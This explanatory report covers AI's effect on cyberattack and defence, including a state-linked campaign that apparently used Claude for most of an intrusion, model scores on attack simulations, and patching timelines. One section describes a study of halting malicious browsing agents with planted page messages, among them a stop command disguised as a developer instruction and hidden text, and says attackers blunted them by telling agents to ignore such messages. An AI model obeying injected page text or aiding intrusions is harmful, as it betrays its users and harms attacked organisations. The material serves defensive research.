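In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work. Claude also made mistakes, such as reporting passwords that didn't work. The campaign predates all the models described above, so it shows what a group could do with much weaker tools.

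AISI tests newer models on simulated networks, where an attack takes a long series of steps. According to Anthropic's May update, AISI found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of its simulations. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed one of them, the 32-step "The Last Ones", in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. With so few attempts, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time if the two models were equally good. Still, a model that succeeds even twice in ten attempts is useful to an attacker who can keep trying.

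Scores on other tests have also risen quickly. In February, *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) gave 28.9% as the best result on CyberGym, which tests whether an AI can reproduce known flaws. In June, OpenAI reported 85.6% for a version of GPT-5.5 it had adapted for security work. The February figure may already have been out of date, so the improvement may have taken longer than four months.

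In November, Google's security researchers found a worrying example of attackers using AI. According to Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026), attackers have begun to let AI agents carry out whole stages of an intrusion, and at least one group no longer needs a person to turn a newly released patch into a working attack. Comparing the old and new versions of a program shows what was wrong with the old one, so each published patch makes everyone who hasn't installed it easier to attack.

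### Stopping a malicious agent from outside

Defenders who can't legally enter an attacker's computer might stop the attacker's AI by placing a message where it will read it. Lee, Kim and Park tested this in *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* with a benchmark called KILLBENCH. They gave web-browsing agents 550 harmful requests, such as collecting people's personal details, and put a message on the second page each agent visited. They counted how often the agent stopped as soon as it read the message, before doing any harm. They also showed the messages to agents doing 250 harmless tasks.

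One message was a warning that cited computer-crime laws. Another was a command to stop, disguised as an instruction from the agent's developer. The third was AutoGuard, hidden text that Lee and colleagues had developed by trial and error on other models. The last was a string of characters that a program had chosen because it tended to make a different model refuse requests.

| Message | Harmful runs stopped, GPT-5.2 | Harmful runs stopped, model without safety training | Harmless tasks completed, GPT-5.2 |
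|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 79% |
| Legal warning | 32% | 0.16% | 2% |
| Direct command | 53% | 36% | 1% |
| AutoGuard | 50% | 39% | 22% |
| String of characters | 6% | 0% | 48% |

The legal warning almost never worked on the model without safety training, an altered open-weight model. The warning relies on an AI's reluctance to break the law, which the alteration had removed. Direct commands and AutoGuard stopped the model more than a third of the time, because it still tended to follow instructions it found on the page.

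An attacker can weaken that habit too. When Lee and colleagues told agents in advance to ignore any such message, AutoGuard's success rate against the model Grok-4.3 fell from 71% to 31%. The test conditions also favoured the defender, because the researchers made sure that every agent that reached the second page saw the message. Real agents might never visit the right page, or might skip that part of it.

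The effect on harmless agents is an even bigger obstacle. A hospital that put a direct command on every page of its website would also stop nearly all the AI assistants that patients use to book appointments. Lee and colleagues suggest putting messages only on sensitive pages, such as those for exporting records in bulk, where stopping a harmless agent would do less harm.

They didn't test other ways to stop an agent, such as having the company that runs the model close the attacker's account. That should be much more reliable, but it wouldn't work against an attacker who runs an open-weight model on a private machine.

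### Lead time and repair time

AI companies can give defenders a head start by letting them use a powerful model to find and repair flaws before attackers have anything similar. Anthropic extended Glasswing in June to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicts that many other companies will have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and that some could release them without safeguards.

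OpenAI gives vetted defenders versions of its models that refuse fewer requests. SiliconANGLE describes two levels of access, Daybreak Blue for most defenders and Daybreak Red for more advanced work. The vetting can be light. Fernholz reports in *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?* that Max Justicz, a company founder who looks for security flaws as a hobby, joined Daybreak Blue by uploading a photo of his driving licence. Within two hours the model had found a severe flaw that could have let hackers take over servers running Ubuntu, a version of the Linux operating system. A criminal with a stolen licence might have done the same. But Justicz complains that OpenAI later made Daybreak Blue less useful. Stricter limits also do nothing about attackers who remove the safeguards from open-weight models.

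The lag between closed and open-weight models gives a rough idea of how long defenders' head start lasts. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. In July AISI put the gap on cyber tasks at four to seven months. Zuckerberg's case for open models depends on everyone having similar AI, but an open release also ends the defenders' head start.

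If half of the remaining unpatched systems get a patch every h days, the share still exposed after t days is

0.5^(t/h).

If h is 60 days, a quarter of the systems are still exposed after four months. The table gives the result for some other combinations.

| Time to patch half of the remaining systems | Exposed after 4 months | After 7 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 6% | 1% | Almost none |
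| 60 days | 25% | 9% | 2% |
| 180 days | 63% | 45% | 25% |

These figures are too optimistic because nobody can install a patch before it exists. Suppose defenders with a four-month lead take a month to find a flaw, another month to check and report it, and two weeks to write the patch. That leaves about 46 days to install it. If half of the remaining unpatched systems get the patch every 60 days, 59% of all the affected systems will still be exposed when the attackers catch up.

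Careful preparation also takes time. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes two months of work with maintainers and security companies to fix critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. Details of one flaw leaked before the agreed date, and the maintainers had to rush out their fix. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) recounts a similar leak in November, which led the security firm that had found a flaw in Java to go public early. Fixes appeared the same afternoon, so Java users had no head start and had to replace the faulty software everywhere they had installed it.

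Someone else may also find the same flaw independently, as the company Wiz did with the PHP flaws. The developers of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to other computers, have several times seen an AI tool find a flaw that another researcher found later. Such overlap helps defenders, as Garfinkel and Dafoe suggested, but it means they can't expect a flaw to stay secret while they prepare.

Attackers sometimes find a flaw before defenders do. Google reported that a suspected Chinese espionage group had been exploiting a flaw in VMware's server software since at least early September, more than two months before a patch existed. Installing patches quickly doesn't help with a flaw like that, but using an AI model to find it before the attackers do would help.

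Defenders can shorten the process by checking less. Canonical, which produces Ubuntu, now lets some customers install patches written by AI agents before its engineers have finished reviewing them. This is reasonable for a small web server but risky for a hospital's medication system. Installing every update immediately is also risky, because an update can be malicious. In November someone slipped a password-stealing program into two releases of an official Microsoft software package.

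### Who gets left behind

Murphy and Stone worry about poorly protected firms, which they call "trailing-edge organizations". They cite a 2025 British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks of release. Only 40% used two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, and 19% had given any staff security training in the previous year. The 32% figure doesn't show how many firms install updates promptly, because some may do so without a written policy and others may ignore the policy they have.

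An average repair time hides these organisations. Suppose 70% of systems belong to well-run firms, which patch half of their unpatched systems every 15 days, and 30% belong to firms that take 180 days to patch half of theirs. After four months, about 19% of all systems are still exposed, and nearly all of them belong to the slow firms. Better tools for the fast firms would barely change that figure.

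The number of patches has also grown. Microsoft released more than 1,400 security fixes in October and nearly 1,100 in November, compared with an average of about 100 a month in 2025, according to Hackaday. It credits AI with finding many of the flaws. The fixes arrive in bundles, so nobody has to install 1,400 separately, but staff still have to test whether each bundle breaks something their organisation depends on.

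OpenAI has promised $1 billion in subsidised access to Daybreak over six months for groups such as local governments, community banks and operators of critical infrastructure. This will help organisations that have someone who can use it, but a hospital with two IT staff may benefit more from suppliers that install updates automatically. Anthropic thinks that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools, but OpenAI told Fernholz that "thousands" of professionals had joined Daybreak.

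Murphy and Stone point out that cheap attacks make small targets worthwhile. This holds even if most attempts fail, as Zhuo and colleagues argue. If each attempt costs £5 and one in 200 brings in £2,000, the average attempt brings in £10, twice its cost.

As a remedy, Zhuo and colleagues propose training AI systems to attack in closed test networks, then using what they learn to build systems that only defend. They accept that the networks would need strict auditing. The Hugging Face incident began in a test of attack skills that OpenAI had intended to keep closed, so the plan's safety depends heavily on how well people build the networks.

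### Whether earlier tools are a good guide

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the Princeton computer scientists who wrote the 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, expect AI to follow the pattern of earlier tools that find software flaws automatically, such as fuzzers. Attackers and defenders could both use fuzzers, but the tools ended up helping defenders, because developers can run them on their own code before release and fix the flaws that attackers would have found with the same tools.

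Some results from 2026 fit this pattern well. Mozilla fixed hundreds of flaws in Firefox before anyone is known to have exploited them. Businesses that scanned their own code with Claude Security patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in its first three weeks, many more than the open-source maintainers patched in that time. Anthropic says this is largely because the businesses could fix their own code without going through volunteers.

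Known attacks have also remained rare compared with known flaws. By November 2026, researchers had catalogued roughly 95,000 flaws that year, but only about 200 of them were on the US government's list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. This offers limited reassurance, because the list leaves out attacks that nobody has noticed, and the percentage will fall whenever AI finds more flaws, even if the number of attacks stays the same. Attackers may also have ignored most flaws because too few people had the skills to use them, and AI could end that shortage.

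Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison is weaker where AI does more than earlier tools did. A fuzzer usually produces a crash, which an expert must then turn into an attack. Mythos Preview produced a working attack on wolfSSL, a security library that billions of devices use. The attack forges the certificates that prove a website is genuine. Developers have since repaired the flaw it exploited. But people with little skill can use a tool that produces working attacks, and they can use it against old software whose developers no longer look for flaws.

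The comparison is also less reliable because defenders had years to learn to use fuzzers, while attackers may have comparable AI within months of the defenders. In November attackers were using the OpenSSH flaw within days of its disclosure, and the US government gave its agencies three days to install the fix. Two-thirds of British businesses had no policy of installing fixes within two weeks.

The earlier pattern therefore seems likely to continue for software whose developer can find a flaw, repair it and send the repair to users automatically, as browser makers do. Software that depends on a different person for each step is in a much worse position. In October a researcher showed that anyone could work out the secret keys that an Indian company used to vouch for websites, because the company had generated them incorrectly. Google Chrome blocked the affected certificates within two hours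 of the report, and Mozilla in under three. An attacker could still use the keys against any other program that trusted the company until someone updated that program.
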